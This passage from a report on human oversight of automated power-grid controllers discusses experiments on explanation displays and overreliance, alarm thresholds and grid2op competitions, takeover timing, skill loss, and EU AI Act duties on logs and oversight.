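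| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |

The students followed about seven of every 25 wrong recommendations with either display, even though the fuller display contained evidence of the errors. When the software had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing above the bar, and when it had miscalculated, the display showed the wrong number. Students decided faster with the fuller display and agreed with the software more often. They seem to have used the explanation mainly as a reason to accept the recommendation.

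The students still made more correct decisions with the fuller display, 86 to 87% compared with about 82% with the sparse one. They had managed 84% in practice missions without any advice, so the recommendations helped only once the students could see the reasoning. Approving every recommendation would have been correct 75% of the time.

That last comparison changes as the controller becomes more reliable. Suppose a supervisor approves 91% of correct proposals and rejects 73% of wrong ones, however reliable the controller is. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this supervisor does better than someone who approves everything only while the controller is right less than about 89% of the time. If approving a wrong action is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, that threshold rises to about 99.4%. Real people would approve more as reliability rose, so the exact thresholds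 mean little. But with a very reliable controller, nearly all of the supervisor's value lies in catching the rare wrong action, and the explanations did not improve that.

The other 67 students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew, correctly, that these labels meant it was right 90% or 60% of the time. They performed no better overall on any measure, although they did use the labels. When the software was highly confident, they followed more of its right recommendations (91% against 87%) but caught fewer of its wrong ones (64% against 74%), and these effects cancelled out. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a low rating would prompt students to study the explanation more closely, so that the labels and explanations would work better together, but they found no sign of this.

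Confident mistakes are also the ones grid operators should fear most. If the controller has no data about the failed boiler at plant B, the failure won't lower its confidence. An older study of pilots flying in icy conditions found that confidence information reduced overreliance, but the low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time. Pilots could improve by doing the opposite, and some reported that they did.

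Other experiments on uncrewed vehicles have had conflicting results on whether transparency helps people deal with wrong advice. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, the software was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intentions, a situation similar to the boiler case. Performance and trust rose with transparency, without extra workload or slower responses. But Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which people with more transparent displays caught fewer errors and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

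People's expectations of how often the software will fail may explain part of this. In a study summarised by Tatasciore and colleagues, Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the software was before each block of missions. When reliability was low, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice. When reliability was high, transparency did not stop them from accepting wrong advice, perhaps because they no longer read the explanation closely. This would be a problem for infrastructure, where a controller has to be highly reliable before anyone will install it.

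Professionals may react similarly. In an experiment, airline pilots reviewed software's proposals for diverting aircraft to other airports, and they verified the proposals less when the software was more transparent. Less checking saves time when the proposals are good, but it can lead pilots to accept a bad one.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) compared giving people extra information with and without a recommendation. People examined the extra information more closely when there was no recommendation, but the information improved their performance only when there was a recommendation. This result counts against designs that withhold the recommendation to make people think, such as Miller's evaluative AI, although Le and colleagues' results supported such designs. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who set the amount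 of information themselves used the software no more accurately than people given a fixed amount.

### Why the reviews disagree

Three reviews have summarized the experiments on transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) examined 17 of them in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* and were cautiously positive. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined results statistically in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Tatasciore and colleagues cite their work among the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without slower decisions or more workload. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, a project connected with Jamieson's research group in Toronto, and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

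| Review | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | Compares the direction of results in 17 experiments | Promising when people judge proposals or supervise, unclear when they only monitor |
| Sargent and colleagues | Meta-analysis | More accurate use of automation, no clear cost in time or workload |
| Rajabiyazdi | Meta-analysis of ten studies | No reliable average improvement in task performance |

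These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, partly because counting results and averaging them can lead to different conclusions. Suppose three experiments find that transparency changes the share of correct decisions by +10, +8 and −6 percentage points. A review that counts directions would correctly report two successes and one failure. A meta-analysis that weights the experiments equally would, also correctly, report an average gain of 4 points with a confidence interval from about −18 to +26, which is too wide to conclude that there is any gain. The lack of a reliable average gain also doesn't show that transparency never works, especially when the experiments differ as much as the nuclear ones did.

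The reviews also combine different outcomes. "Performance" may mean accepting correct proposals, rejecting wrong ones, responding quickly or spotting an alarm. A fuller display can improve one of these and leave another unchanged. In a 2023 talk, Rajabiyazdi listed understanding, appropriate trust, task performance and situation awareness as separate objectives of transparency. An average across different outcomes can hide the result that matters most in a control room.

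The effect of explanations also depends on the operator's task. In the six experiments where people responded to proposals, van de Merwe and colleagues mostly found more accurate decisions without added workload, although response times rose in some experiments and fell in others. Where people supervised automation and stepped in when needed, the results were moderately positive, apart from the third nuclear experiment. In the six experiments where people only monitored, the results were unclear, and only one experiment measured situation awareness, workload and performance together. This is unfortunate because monitoring is what operators still do when the controller acts by itself.

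The word "transparency" covers different displays. Many experiments follow Chen and colleagues' three-level scheme, but Skraaning and colleagues found that designers put the same information at different levels, sometimes within a single display. Several experiments also compared only degrees of transparency, with no non-transparent baseline. Skraaning and colleagues considered it premature to call the scheme validated and judged any effects on situation awareness to be small.

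The most recent meta-analysis, Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025), combined 35 studies of automation that shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change. Such systems reduced workload and moderately improved performance and trust. Johnson reports that they worked better when the display clearly showed the current mode and the reason for a change. But the averages compare this kind of automation with fixed automation or manual work, so they don't isolate the effect of the explanations.

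All these reviews rest on a thin base of professional experience. Twelve of van de Merwe and colleagues' 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local volunteers. Only four used experts, and in two of those the experts were car drivers. Among the larger trials, those with professionals and those with known wrong advice hardly overlap:

| Trial | Participants | Errors by the software | Effect of more transparency |
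|---|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | 32 air traffic controllers | None described | No overall effect on acceptance |
| TAPAS, conflict resolution | Air traffic controllers | Malfunctions when the software acted alone | Not compared |
| Hurter and colleagues | 11 experts and 10 students | None described | Experts preferred the plainest display |
| Ship navigation | 34 navigators | Participants interpreted the system's plans | Better understanding, longer reading |
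| Nuclear plant, single components | Licensed operators | Plant disturbances to handle | Faster responses, more deviations noticed |
| Nuclear plant, whole procedure | Licensed operators | Plant disturbances to handle | Fewer deviations noticed |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 131 students | Wrong in 25% of missions | More right advice followed, no more wrong advice caught |

A grid company could fill the gap with its own trial, but it would have to plant the errors. To test whether a new display raises the share of wrong proposals that operators catch from 73% to 85%, it would need about 180 wrong proposals for each display by the usual statistical standards. If the controller is wrong once in 100 proposals, that would take 18,000 proposals per display in normal service. In a simulator, it would take 30 operators who each faced six planted errors per display, or somewhat more operators because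 the same person tends to make the same kind of mistake.

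## Warnings, takeover and loss of skill

A supervisor who cannot check every action needs to know which ones to check. A controller can estimate how likely its action is to fail and warn the supervisor when the estimate passes a threshold. If the action has already failed, or the controller has run out of options, the warning starts a takeover, in which the supervisor returns to manual control. Takeover is the hardest part of the supervisor's job, and supervisors get little practice at it when the controller works well.

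### Setting the threshold

Simulating an action under many forecasts gives an estimate of its chance of failure. If the controller in the invented case simulates its 240 MW cut at plant B under 20 forecasts and the line still overloads in three, the estimated chance of failure is 15%. Engineers can also train several controllers separately and see how often they disagree, or measure how far the present state of the grid is from anything in the training data. None of these methods would reveal the failed boiler at plant B, because every forecast and every controller would be based on the assumption that the plant works.

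The right threshold depends on what a check costs and what it prevents. Let *p* be the estimated chance that an action is wrong, *C* the cost of a check, *L* the loss from a wrong action, and *r* the share of wrong actions that the supervisor stops after a warning. A check is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the controller should warn when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

If a check costs 100 euros and a wrong action 10,000, the warning threshold is 1% for a supervisor who stops every wrong action. It is about 1.4% for one who stops 73%, as the students did in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. The threshold should rise when two other alerts are waiting, because six minutes spent on a weak warning can then make the supervisor miss a deadline. The higher threshold lets more wrong actions through when the grid is under most strain.

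### Why most warnings are false

Suppose a controller takes 500 actions a day and 1% of them are wrong. The warning system flags 90% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. On an average day, that is 4.5 of the 5 wrong actions and about 25 of the 495 right ones, or about 29 warnings, of which about 15% are real. Checking them all at six minutes each takes nearly three hours.

The first row below is this case, and the others change the threshold or the controller.

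| Wrong actions | Wrong actions flagged | Right actions flagged | Warnings a day | Real warnings | Wrong actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 29 | 15% | One every 2 days |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 8 | 38% | Two a day |
| 1% | 98% | 15% | 79 | 6% | One every 10 days |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 25 | 2% | One every 20 days |

In the last row, the controller is ten times as reliable, yet the supervisor gets almost as many warnings, and nearly all of them are false. Someone who has dismissed 50 consecutive false warnings will probably not spend a full six minutes on the next one.

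The warnings are still useful. In the first case, a supervisor who checks the 29 flagged actions finds as many errors as one who checks 450 at random. A second check could reduce the number of false warnings. Suppose it caught 90% of the wrong actions and flagged 5% of the right ones, independently of the first check. If the supervisor saw only actions flagged by both checks, there would be about five warnings a day, 77% of them real, and about one wrong action a day would get no warning. But two checks that use the same forecast are not independent and will tend to be wrong about the same actions.

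### Competitions in raising the alarm

RTE has tested how well controllers can predict their own failures. In 2019 it launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which programs operate a simulated grid, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. The 2021 edition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), also scored the programs on their warnings to an imaginary operator.

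Each program had to run a grid for 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps, while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The program could send an alarm that named one of three regions. To represent the operator's limited attention, it had a budget of at most three alarms, which refilled at 1.5 a day. When the grid failed, an alarm counted only if the program had sent it between 10 and 60 minutes earlier, ideally 35. A later alarm left an operator too little time to study the problem, and an earlier one was too vague.

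A week without a failure earned 100 points for alarms, and a failure without a valid alarm cost 200. A valid alarm earned up to 100 points, depending on its timing, and about a third less if it named the wrong region. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid 70%. About 100 people took part. These are the results of the two best programs:

| | Winner | Second place |
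|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Operating score | 59.8 | 54.7 |

The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them would remove an overload. The second program reacted to overloads with fixed rules, and it also had a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm was and could trigger one when the estimate exceeded 70%. It used its budget faster. In one week, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed and did not have enough budget left for another.

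The base-rate problem appears here too. The winner kept the grid running for about 130 simulated days in all and sent 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 in total, but only eight failures occurred. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to real danger that the program then escaped, but an operator would still have responded to most of them needlessly.

Marot and colleagues also tried a simple alarm rule on two programs, one that never acted and one that acted skilfully. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 runs for the passive program but only 10 for the skilful one. Adding a simulation of further line failures raised these figures to 21 and 13. A skilful program prevents the failures that are easy to predict, so those that remain are harder to predict.

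The 2023 edition used a larger grid and asked for something more specific. A program had to send an alert when it expected that it could not cope with the loss of a particular line in the next hour. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the standard reward for training programs to do this, which takes effect once the opponent has disconnected the line:

| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout |
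|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

If *p* is the chance of a blackout, the average reward is 3*p* − 1 for an alert and 1 − 11*p* for silence. The alert is better when *p* is above one in seven (about 14%). A program trained this way should therefore accept up to six needless alerts for each correct warning of a blackout. The right ratio depends on the control room, but the reward at least makes this one explicit.

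The software company Artelys won that edition. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports an alert score of 61 for its own program and 49 for the runner-up. Alerts counted for 25% of the total, operation for 60% and the use of renewable energy for 15%, according to RTE (2023). Without the alerts, the runner-up would have won by 69 points to 66. The competition thus rewarded a slightly worse controller that gave better warnings of its own limits, which seems the right choice for a control room.

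No operator took part in either competition. The attention budget is a formula, and the organisers chose the 35-minute ideal by judgement and expected to adjust it. The results show that programs can often predict their own failures, but not that a person who received the alarm could have saved the grid.

### A takeover, minute by minute

Suppose the controller in the invented case orders plant B to cut its output and the plant does not respond. The supervisor then has to solve the problem by hand. The times are invented.

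| Step | What the supervisor does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notices the alert and stops other work | 1 |
| Reorientation | Finds out the state of the grid and what the controller has already ordered | 3 |
| Diagnosis | Works out what failed and which data to trust | 4 |
| Manual action | Chooses an action, tests it in the simulator and orders it | 3 |
| Response | Waits while plant A reduces its output | 6 |

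The total is 17 minutes, compared with 13 for approving an ordinary proposal, because the supervisor starts without a proposal and has to work out the situation again. The line overloads at minute 20, so the warning must come by minute 3 to meet the time test. A controller that first looked for another solution for five minutes would hand over too late, because plant A would not finish until minute 22.

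A rule that calls the operator only after the search for a solution has failed, like the 2021 winner's, can leave the operator too little time. The winner's three failures classed as unwarned each had an alarm, but it came 10 minutes beforehand, which was too late to count. A controller should warn while it is still searching if the time left is close to what a person would need.

The explanation that a supervisor needs at this moment is different from the one that accompanies a proposal. The reasons for choosing plant B no longer matter. If the warning arrives at minute 3, a useful message would be:

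| Content | Message |
|---|---|
| What failed | Plant B has not started its 240 MW reduction |
| Present state | Line will reach 460 MW. Order to plant B withdrawn, no other orders pending |
| Time left | 17 minutes to the overload, 11 minutes to order a cut at plant A |
| Last safe option | Lower plant A by 100 MW |

The pending orders are easy to forget. If the controller's order to plant B remained active and the boiler recovered, both plants would cut their output and the grid would lose far more generation than necessary. The message also has to state whether the controller has stopped acting, or the supervisor and the software may issue conflicting orders.

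If the message shortens reorientation and diagnosis from seven minutes to four, the warning can come as late as minute 6. But the last safe option must not depend on whatever failed. If the forecast is wrong, an option calculated from it may be wrong too, and a hurried supervisor is unlikely to notice. It would be safer to calculate such options beforehand, for a range of conditions, and have operators approve them when they are not under pressure. A fallback controller can also hold the grid steady for a few minutes while the supervisor reorients and diagnoses the problem.

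### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why takeovers are likely to go badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of difficult ones, which the operator has to do with less practice than before.

Suppose an operator resolves 200 overloads a year by hand, and four of them are unusual. A controller that handles the other 196 leaves the operator to practise only on the four it cannot solve. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skill and knowledge of how a process behaves fade without use. People develop that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so watching the controller's decisions on a screen is a poor substitute.

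Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The first generation of supervisors may cope well because they learned to run the system manually, but their successors will not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

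The argument applies closely to grids, an opening example in Bainbridge's paper. In 2020, Marot and colleagues named over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. They also noted that an operator can need months of manual studies to learn an unfamiliar part of the grid. A company that lost this knowledge could not restore it during an emergency.

### What the experiments found

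Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted software as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or also took over later stages.

The experiments measured such different things that the researchers compared rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions by degree of automation and by results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always went with a higher score and −1 if it always went with a lower one. These are the averages:

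| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people with routine work but worsened their performance when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. The harm seemed greatest once software began to choose actions as well as analyse information. Crossing that boundary had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure. The researchers therefore recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever takeovers are a serious concern.

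The evidence for this boundary is thin. Only two of the six experiments that crossed it measured performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin group that co-wrote the meta-analysis. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Rankings also leave out the size of an effect, so a small but reliable loss counts as much as a disastrous one.

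Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the trade-off exists in real workplaces. They tested different degrees of automation with professional operators in a realistic nuclear simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that this was not a proper test. They objected to the choice of automation and the measure of situation awareness, and noted that the study did not measure routine performance and perhaps had too few participants. They added that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off.

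Neither side has settled the question for control rooms. Professional operators may well cope better than students, as the air traffic controllers did when the software malfunctioned in the TAPAS trials, but those controllers still directed traffic by hand in their daily work. Experiments that last hours or days can measure how badly people lose track of a situation, but not what happens to a skill after five years of disuse, which is the more serious part of Bainbridge's argument.

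### What operators expect

Grid operators seem to want automation but also worry about it. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators reported that a more volatile grid requires more active balancing. They regarded automation as essential but were concerned about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Bad experiences with outdated systems and too many tools made them hesitant.

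*Being in Control*, Svensson's thesis based on interviews and questionnaires, reports that the volatile grid has moved operators from monitoring towards action. Operators and other experts expect automation to make the work more passive again and to cause difficulty when systems fail. If they are right, operators will get plenty of practice only for a limited period. That would be a good time for companies to record how operators solve unusual problems, before the controller takes over routine work.

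Fifteen answers are too few to show how common these views are, and attitudes are weak evidence of how people will perform. The complaint about tool overload is still worth taking seriously, since a warning system would add another tool.

### Practice by hand

Operators could keep their skills by continuing to do some of the work themselves, and Marot and colleagues recommended regular training and manual problem-solving in 2020. However, the controller is often better at the work. Swissgrid's autopilot probably saves about 30 million euros a year, or roughly 80,000 a day, so ordering reserves by hand one day a month would cost about 1 million a year. That is affordable if it keeps operators able to take over, but a company would have to measure whether it does.

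Running the grid manually on ordinary days mostly gives operators practice on ordinary problems. It maintains their feel for the grid and familiarity with the tools, which would help them reorient faster in a takeover, but it does little to prepare them for rare failures. An easier variation is for operators to solve some cases before seeing the controller's solution, which also produces a record of where the two solutions differ.

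### Training for failures

Simulators can reproduce the rare cases. An instructor can freeze a sensor, give the controller a wrong forecast or stop a plant from responding to its commands, then time each step from the warning to the manual action. The results would replace the invented 17 minutes above with measured times, including those of the slowest operators. If a company's operators need 25 minutes to take over, a controller that warns them 20 minutes ahead is unsafe even if its warnings are accurate.

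The faults should include controller failures that produce no warning, so that operators don't learn to treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Experience of failures during training affects how people work with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis gave participants that kind of training. Their results may therefore exaggerate the harm to well-prepared operators. On the other hand, people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, which makes them more alert than they would be on an uneventful night shift.

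Software can also help operators learn during normal work. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose, without reporting results, four ways to design it for this purpose. The software can explain its assistance, let operators explore a problem, require them to contribute, or show them patterns in their own decisions. The last could reveal, for example, that an operator always chooses plant A even when plant B is clearly better.

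### Automation that hands work back

Adaptive automation takes over tasks when the operator has too much to do and returns them when the operator has too little. In a control room, the controller might resolve three simultaneous overloads itself, then leave a simple one to the operator on a quiet afternoon. This would give the operator practice when it is least disruptive.

The difficult part is the handoff between operator and software, which *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) studied with 24 US Army aviators. In a desktop simulation, each aviator watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and managed fuel, all at the same time. A model estimated workload from the tasks in progress, and software used the estimate to decide when to automate a task or give it back. The software either made the switch itself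 (a forced handoff) or only suggested it (a voluntary one). The aviators tried both kinds with and without a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handoff, for ten minutes each.

| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
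| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload rated afterwards (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Voluntary handoffs were clearly associated with better understanding and better handling of radio calls. The aviators also spent less time watching the fuel task while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-founded trust. Part of the gain in understanding may be an artefact, because one question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who had pressed the switches themselves would naturally remember.

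In their study of transparency, Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and that aviators predicted events and multitasked better without it, so they recommend hiding such information by default in demanding operations. Their published averages show the opposite for prediction and multitasking, and the aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed with or without the panel. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the study is a poor reason to remove explanations from a control room. As in the earlier trials, understanding was slightly lower with the panel.

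The result on voluntary handoffs is more useful, but it covers only handoffs that the software could postpone. In this study, workload triggered the handoffs and the automation never broke down. When a controller fails, the supervisor cannot decline the work. Voluntary handoffs are therefore best for returning routine tasks to operators. They should have a limit on how long operators can refuse them, because a tired operator who always leaves the controller in charge would lose the practice that the handoffs are meant to provide.

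## Legal duties, approval and records

A company can voluntarily measure how quickly its operators take over from an autonomous controller and how many wrong proposals they catch. In the EU, the law most likely to require something similar is the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties on logs, transparency and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. No infrastructure controller has to meet those duties before December 2027, and many control-room tools will probably never have to.

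### Which controllers count as high-risk

Point 2 of the Act's Annex III lists as high-risk those AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a grid controller is high-risk therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed in July 2026.

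An AI system now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for assistance, automation or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider, the company that develops the system, determines its purpose. A grid controller that its provider describes as a way to save money should still count under the second test if a wrong action could start a cascading failure.

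The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples for companies, shows how officials apply the term:

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Listed without a detailed reason |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | Only adds to the operator's information |
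| Warns the grid control centre of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several, and it does not act by itself |
| Forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |

The two anomaly detectors could be the same software described differently. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a narrow gateway. The Commission's full guidelines on it were still a draft in September 2026.

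In its argument about the outage warning, the Commission points out that a false warning causes no outage, but it does not discuss a missing warning. Operators who have come to rely on the tool may assume the grid is safe when it gives no warning. The tool is one precaution among several only if they keep using the others.

On this reading, the high-risk duties would not cover most advisory tools in control rooms, probably including a tool like GridOptions. RTE's zone controllers are more likely to be covered because they are designed to prevent overloads and act within seconds. They use optimisation rather than a neural network, but that may not exempt them, because the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, includes systems based on search and optimisation in its list of AI technologies for assessment bodies. Transmission companies must meet the EU's grid security requirements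 whatever software they use, including tools outside the high-risk category.

Air traffic and rail are not in Annex III, but their safety laws have to take account of the Act's requirements. Machinery has moved to a similar arrangement, under which the Commission has to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules. This will affect some controllers in industrial plants.

### When the duties apply

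The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment, including the new definition of a safety component |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including electricity, gas, water and road traffic |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and the new machinery requirements |
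| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already in service when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that had installed one zone controller before December 2027 could keep installing identical ones afterwards. It is unclear whether retraining a learned controller on new data would count as a significant change. If it does, companies will have a reason to keep using controllers trained on old data, even after a rule change like the one Swissgrid expected to disrupt its Optimizer.

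### What the Act requires

The articles of the EU AI Act that matter most for supervision are *Article 12*, *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission. Articles 12 to 14 concern the design of the system, while Article 26 concerns the deployer, here the company that runs the infrastructure.

| Article | Main requirements | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
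| 12, logs | The system can automatically record events that reveal risks and let companies monitor it | Which events, since only remote biometric identification has a minimum list |
| 13, transparency | Deployers can interpret the output. Instructions state the tested accuracy and what may reduce it | Whether the system has to explain each output |
| 14, oversight | People can understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state | How much time they need and how many errors they should catch |
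| 26, deployers | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support. The company monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months | How a company proves that its staff can intervene |

Explanations can help meet Articles 13 and 14, but neither article requires a particular kind. Article 13 mentions information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", so tables of predicted effects like those in GridOptions might be enough. Neither article mentions faithfulness. An imitation tree that matched a controller on calm days but failed in emergencies could make the controller's output look easy to interpret, although a provider who knew of the failure would have to disclose it as a limitation.

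The power to override is of little use after the decision deadline. Stopping the controller would not by itself make the grid safe either, because the overload in the invented case would continue. A grid company would need a fallback controller or an approved plan before it could claim that its stop button leaves the grid in a safe state.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency towards overreliance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for countering this bias between providers and deployers. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since the students whom Tatasciore and colleagues told how reliable the software was still accepted more than a third of its confident mistakes.

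Under Article 26, if the company has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Operators who have lost the skill to work by hand could hardly do this safely, which is another reason to keep up manual practice.

People outside the control room are entitled to less explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation, but it expressly excludes the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. If a controller cuts a solar plant's output, the owner cannot use this article to demand the reasons, though other laws may provide that right.

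### Aviation

Aviation law governs air traffic software. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules in several areas of that law, without disrupting the existing approval system. Meanwhile, applicants work from an EASA concept paper, which offers guidance but does not guarantee approval.

The concept paper covers explainability in two parts, one for developers and the people who examine the system after operations, and the other for the people who use it during operations. Under the second part, applicants should decide when an explanation appears, considering how urgent the situation is. Air traffic controllers distinguished the same two uses of explanation in the TAPAS trials. The paper also has objectives for human-AI teaming and for handling errors and failures, and its demands vary with the risk of the application.

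EASA is turning this guidance into rules. It published a first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026. In the summer of 2026, EASA (2026) consulted on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation. These additions matter for learned controllers, but the comment period closed only in August, so their developers still have no settled rules to design for.

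### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for grid controllers. In December 2025 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the systems that control physical equipment. These voluntary principles advise companies to keep people in the loop, provide a safe fallback, and not let language models make safety decisions.

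NERC, which sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, requires companies to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators. This requirement applies whatever software is in use, but meeting it does not show that operators have time to check what the software proposes.

### What an approval file would contain

In aviation, an authority examines the evidence before a system goes into service. For the uses in Annex III of the AI Act, outside assessment bodies currently deal only with biometric systems, so the provider of a grid controller would assess its own product. A self-assessment is more convincing if it contains measurements that someone else could repeat. For the invented case, the file might look like this:

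| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | The grid layouts, loads and forecast errors for which engineers tested the controller, and what happens outside them, such as when a neighbouring line is out for repair |
| Time test | Measured times for the slowest operators as well as the average, and the number of simultaneous alerts that one person can handle |
| Safety filter | The limits, the value of *g*, the treatment of orders that have not yet taken effect, and the fallback |
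| Explanations | Tests that change each named cause and run the controller again, including in emergencies |
| Operator trial | The share of planted errors that operators caught, with and without explanations |
| Takeover | Measured times from warning to manual action, including failures without a warning |
| Records | A sample log, and proof that engineers can rerun a past decision from it |

The operator trial measures how much protection the supervisor provides. Suppose the controller makes 20 proposals a day and 1% of them are wrong, which is 73 a year. If operators catch 73% of the planted errors in a realistic trial, about 20 wrong proposals a year will get past them. The company has to show that the filter would stop the dangerous ones, or that it can tolerate the consequences. A file stating only that a trained operator approves every action would leave out how many wrong proposals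 are likely to be approved.

A company that builds an assistant on someone else's language model also needs that supplier's cooperation. The amended AI Act requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the provider of a high-risk system needs. The supplier of a complete AI system does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly ruled out turning that system into a high-risk one. A grid company should check for such an exclusion before it starts building, because it could otherwise become responsible for a system whose failure modes it cannot examine.

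### The log

Article 12 leaves companies to decide what a grid controller's log contains. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the information the controller had, what the operator saw and what the operator did. For the invented case, with the alert at 14:00, the entries could be:

| Time | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Forecast of 460 MW on the line, with 240 MW assumed available at plant B | Controller |
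| 14:00 | Proposal to lower plant B by 240 MW, the rejected alternative at plant A, and the software version | Controller |
| 14:01 | Explanation as it appeared on the screen | Display |
| 14:04 | Operator opens the simulation of the cut | Display |
| 14:07 | Operator approves, without a comment | Display |
| 14:07 | Filter passes the order unchanged | Filter |
| 14:13 | Plant B's output is 240 MW lower and the line carries 400 MW | Grid sensors |

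Six months is a short time to keep such a log. The expert panel on the April 2025 Iberian blackout published its final report in 2026, so logs kept for only six months would have expired before the panel finished. Rare failures also take years to accumulate. The Act sets a minimum, and companies may keep logs for longer.

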